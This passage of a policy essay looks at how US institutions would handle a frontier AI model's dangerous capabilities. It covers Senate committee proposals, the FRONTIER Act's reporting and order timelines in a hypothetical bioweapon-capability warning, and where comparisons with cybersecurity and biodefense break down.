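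Van Hollen responded with a different plan, which would move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate, set up a joint committee with the House and give existing committees a stronger part in oversight (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also wants both chambers involved, as it argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance for Action*. Schumer beat Van Hollen for the caucus leadership and announced his leadership team on December 3, according to Stanton (2026), in *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*. His win did not settle what kind of committee the caucus should create.

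The Senate can set up its own select committee by resolution, while a joint committee needs the House to agree. A joint committee would let members of both chambers hear the same evidence, but such committees usually study a subject and leave legislation to other committees.

Both have a better chance than the Solarium Commission's proposal for a cybersecurity committee, which would have taken jurisdiction from the existing ones. Hickenlooper's wording avoids a fight over jurisdiction but gives up most of the benefit, since agencies and companies would have one more committee to answer. The new committee might be most useful for asking who in the government is responsible for a danger that crosses departments, which no existing committee has a reason to ask.

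A committee also can't force a vote in the full Senate. In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their existing AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so any AI law will need Republican support, as well as Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

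### A hypothetical case: a warning about biological weapons

Suppose a large American developer finds in its own tests that an unreleased model gives serious help with biological weapons, and tells the government on March 1, 2027. Under the rules of late 2026, these would be the answers to the basic questions.

Federal law does not require the company to tell anyone. The company would probably call the Commerce center if it has a testing agreement there. The NSA's designation process covers hacking ability, so this model might not qualify for it. Neither June document requires the center to alert HHS, although HHS has most of the government's medical expertise.

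The Commerce center can test a company's AI systems with the company's consent. The Energy Department's laboratories have relevant experience and could help. The center might need to borrow people from them, given its $10 million budget.

No agency has a general power to stop the release. The June order explicitly rejects mandatory licensing, as the law firm Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) explains. Commerce could use export controls, as it did with Mythos, but those are meant to control foreign access. The rules on dangerous pathogens apply to laboratories that hold the pathogens, not to AI models. In practice, officials would ask the company to wait, and a responsible company would agree.

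Several people could plausibly claim to lead. Jay Clayton's task force coordinates AI policy, but its 120 days would be over by March. The national security adviser has few biosecurity staff, and one official was running the pandemic office in July. The FBI would lead an investigation if someone tried to use the model in an attack, but it would be better to settle who leads before then.

The company in this example cooperates. If it decided to release the model anyway, the outcome would depend on whether someone close to Trump persuaded him to intervene.

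If the FRONTIER Act were in force and the under secretary had rules, staff and licensed verifiers, the company would have to report a catastrophic risk from its models, including models it uses only internally. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk explicitly covers biological weapons. If the verification organization judged the risk imminent on March 2, it would have until March 5 to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. A provisional order issued on March 5 would run until April 19. A final order starting that day would last until July 18, and the secretary would need a new finding to continue it.

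The bill would therefore determine who is told about the model and who can stop it. The company might still argue that an unreleased model is not an "impending" danger, and a court could agree. Anthropic's October draft would require a judge to hear that argument before the government could block the model, delaying action when speed mattered most. Amodei's plan would place evaluators in the laboratory, so they might notice the problem before the company reported it.

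If Congress also passed H.R. 9363, an order could be harder to justify. The center's tests might be the best evidence for one, but they would rely on access that the company gave voluntarily, and the bill bars governments from using information obtained that way to regulate the company. Congress would have to write an exception for emergencies.

Even a successful order would deal only with the model. Someone would still have to decide whether to warn hospitals, DNA suppliers and allied governments, and whether HHS should start work on treatments in case another developer's model had the same ability. Medical preparations take far longer than finding and patching software flaws, as defenders could do after Mythos. The FRONTIER Act assigns none of this work. Frazier's plan would not help because it covers cyber risks, and dividing the rules among agencies would probably give biology to HHS,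 which has no authority over AI developers.

### Where the comparison fails

The case also shows how AI differs from cybersecurity and biodefense. A few companies hold most of the AI capability that worries the government, so officials could control the danger at its source, which is rarely possible with a virus or a foreign hacker. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could order an American developer to hold back a model, and a court would have jurisdiction over the developer's offices, bank accounts and executives.

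The advantage has limits. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, others can copy them, and no order can reliably recall the copies. Foreign developers are much harder to control. Companies also know more about their models than officials do. A health department can study a virus without anyone's permission, but government testers need a developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

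AI also changes faster than the cybersecurity and biodefense institutions have worked. The biodefense steering committee took almost two years to settle how it would make decisions. In June 2026 alone, the administration was dealing with Mythos, another Anthropic model called Fable, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary 180 days to write the main rules and developers a year to publish their plans. If it became law in March 2027, the plans would be due in March 2028, and the companies would probably have released several more generations of models by then.

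Kupor's warning about fixed rules applies particularly to the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the under secretary could raise but not lower. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model below the threshold, the model would fall outside the law until Congress amended it. CISA's catalog of exploited flaws suits a changing field better because the agency can update it within a day.

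The biggest difference is that AI needs regulation as well as coordination. Most of the earlier remedies dealt only with federal agencies, which already answer to the president, while a company can sue, lobby Congress or move work abroad. Cases in which agencies confronted private organizations, such as the pathogen rules and the EPA's failure with water systems, suggest that clear legal authority matters, but they are too few and too different to show how a regulator of AI companies would perform. Agencies that approve drugs, certify aircraft or license nuclear plants would offer better evidence.
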